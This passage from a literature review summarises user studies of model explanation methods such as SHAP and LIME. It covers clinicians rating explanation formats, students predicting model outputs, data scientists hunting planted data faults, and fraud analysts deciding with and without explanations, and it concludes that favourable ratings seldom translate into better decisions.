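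Comparisons between explanation formats are more informative. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians who prescribed blood products before operations. Explanations designed for clinicians scored higher than raw SHAP plots for acceptance, trust and usability. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts preferred reworked SHAP formats to the standard bar plots and heatmaps of single words, and rated plots of symptoms combined with written summaries highest. The standard SHAP plot is probably not the best way to present Shapley values to doctors.

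A pilot study in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) asked ten clinicians to rate several kinds of explanation out of 5. SHAP's global plots scored 4.5 and LIME's explanations scored 3.1, and one comment described LIME as too technical for routine use. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the SHAP plots summarised a whole dataset while LIME explained predictions for single patients.

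The same clinicians gave a rating of 4.2 to statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%", and one praised them as guidance for counselling patients. Such statements describe the model's behaviour, not the effect of treatment, so the high rating may reflect a misunderstanding.

Users may also approve of an explanation because it seems plausible rather than because it is faithful to the model. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers in which clinicians looked for clinical plausibility in SHAP explanations, while developers cared more about understanding the model. If a model relies on a meaningless pattern, a faithful explanation will look implausible, and users may rate it poorly as a result.

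Stated trust is also a poor predictor of behaviour. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on a model. Some relied on it too much and others too little.

### Predicting what a model will do

People who understand a model should be able to predict its output for new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students worked with neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. One version of the test went as follows:

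1. Students study 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They return to the 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the new inputs again.

In another version, students predicted how an edit to the input would change the model's output. Hase and Bansal balanced correct and incorrect model predictions so that students could not succeed simply by working out the true answer.

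With LIME, accuracy on the census data rose by 11.3 percentage points from an average starting level of 70.7%, with a 95% margin of error of 8.8 points. On film reviews, it rose by only 1.0 point, with a margin of 9.6. The census result is the best evidence that LIME helps people predict a model, but it is not strong, because it was the only significant result among ten combinations of method and dataset, and its p-value of 0.014 would not pass a strict correction for ten tests. On the same data, accuracy rose by just 0.3 points with a composite explanation that included LIME's. The extra material may have distracted the students, or chance may have inflated LIME's gain.

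Students also rated the explanations, and their ratings did not predict which ones helped. They considered the composite among the best.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar two-phase design to explanations that language models write about their own outputs. A good result on such a test would not guarantee better decisions, because Buçinca and colleagues found that success at predicting a model's output did not predict success at a real task (cited in Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*).

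### Finding a model's faults

Data scientists know how models work and have a reason to look for errors. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 of them at a large technology company. Five used SHAP to examine boosted trees. The other six used a generalised additive model, a sum of functions of single features that a program can plot directly. Both models predicted income from census data in which the researchers had planted faults. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predicted income jump at that age.

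The participants noticed 2.5 of six issues on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. Two of the six took little investigation to notice, such as whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work today. Participants detected the four faults planted in the data in only 11 of 44 possible cases. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at age 38 and could not explain it, but still decided that it made sense.

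A survey of 197 data scientists then compared the tools on a larger scale. Participants who used the additive model read the plots more accurately than those who used SHAP and found the task less demanding. About half of the participants saw plots with rearranged feature names, which made the least important features appear most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and considered it just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

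Neither study included a group that worked without a tool, so SHAP may still have helped people find more faults than they would have found alone. The husky experiment had a more encouraging result, but its fault was visible in a picture and the students had just been asked how the classifier worked. An odd bend in a curve for age is harder to notice, especially for someone who can invent a reason for it.

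### Making better decisions

To measure the value of an explanation, a study has to compare people who see the model's prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that an earlier test of SHAP with five anaesthetists lacked this comparison. The anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen better with both predictions and explanations than with neither, but the predictions alone might have helped as much.

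Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, compared the decisions of three professional fraud analysts with and without explanations. The analysts review online payments that a random forest is uncertain about. They first saw only the transaction data, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP or a third method for decision trees in addition to both. Half of the payments were fraudulent.

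Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts but made it more realistic. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in normal work, and analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. Some explanations were fakes that listed random features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

They also measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would earn. In this calculation, blocking a legitimate order costs 0.8 times its value and accepting a fraudulent one costs 3 times its value. Accepting a legitimate order earns 4 times its value, because the customer may return.

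| Information shown | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| With random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
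| With irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 study, the score lowered the analysts' accuracy to about chance. Adding explanations appeared to restore most of the lost accuracy, but none of the differences between score alone and score with explanation was statistically significant. In the 2022 study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and no explanation improved their decisions further. TreeSHAP made them significantly slower. Explanations with random features did as well as the real ones.

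Accuracy is a poor measure of performance in the 2022 study, because approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time. If all orders had the same value, that policy would have lost about 13% of the revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

The analysts felt that the real explanations helped. They were sure of their decision in 36% of cases with LIME and in 24% with the score alone. They reported less confidence with the fake explanations, so they could recognise a poor explanation, but the real explanations did not improve their decisions.

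Three analysts and about 75 fraudulent payments per condition are too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The conditions also came in a fixed order, and TreeSHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw, so its novelty may account for some of the delay. The later study is still stronger because its task and measure of success are closer to the analysts' real work.

Evidence from medicine is similar. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that clinicians generally rated feature attributions favourably, but the most rigorous studies were less positive. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a map of the influential pixels. When an explanation led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. The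 maps came from SmoothGrad, which uses a network's gradients, so the result applies to LIME and SHAP only by analogy.

Explanations do help in some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people judged texts with the help of a model. All three kinds of explanation improved decisions when people had to spot deceptive texts, but made little difference when they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations contained little relevant information that the readers lacked. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected something similar in fraud detection, where the model may use the same signals as the analysts.

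On this account, beginners should gain more than experts. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experienced ones did not benefit significantly.

Fluent explanations do not necessarily help people make more accurate decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by explanations from a language model. Of the 80 people who saw only predictions, 24 were more accurate than the model. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. This matters for SHAP because designers increasingly turn its numbers into fluent text, the kind of format clinicians prefer.

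### Use at work

Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018), in *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, built two dashboards for Achmea, a Dutch insurer that looked for fraud in sick-leave policies. The dashboards used techniques related to EXPLAIN and LIME, including varying a single feature at a time and extracting simple rules that held near the case being explained. The techniques identified different features as important, but the five fraud experts who tried the dashboards trusted what they saw, even when the researchers challenged them to question it. They also mistook the explanations for causes of fraud. They found the dashboards very useful and thought they understood cases faster, but the study did not measure whether they caught more fraud.

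One hospital used SHAP to explain nurses' work schedules. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at the explanations, and that nurses who looked more often tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46). However, satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The study did not test whether the nurses understood the explanations correctly.

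Researchers have paid much less attention to users of EXPLAIN. Robnik-Šikonja lists two 2017 papers he wrote with Marko Bohanec and Mirjana Kljajić Borštnar, one on explaining sales predictions and one on using explained models in business decisions. Both are applications rather than controlled comparisons of people with and without EXPLAIN.

Hase and Bansal's experiment comes closest to such a comparison. One of their methods scored the features of the census data as EXPLAIN does, but with conditional removal. Students' accuracy rose by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of 10.1. However, the students also saw a similar example from the training data, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the scores alone.

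No user study of GoldenEye appears to exist, so it is unknown whether seeing its groups helps people understand a classifier better. Researchers could test this with the method of Kaur and colleagues, by planting an interaction in the data and counting how many people find it with GoldenEye's groups, with SHAP plots and with no tool.
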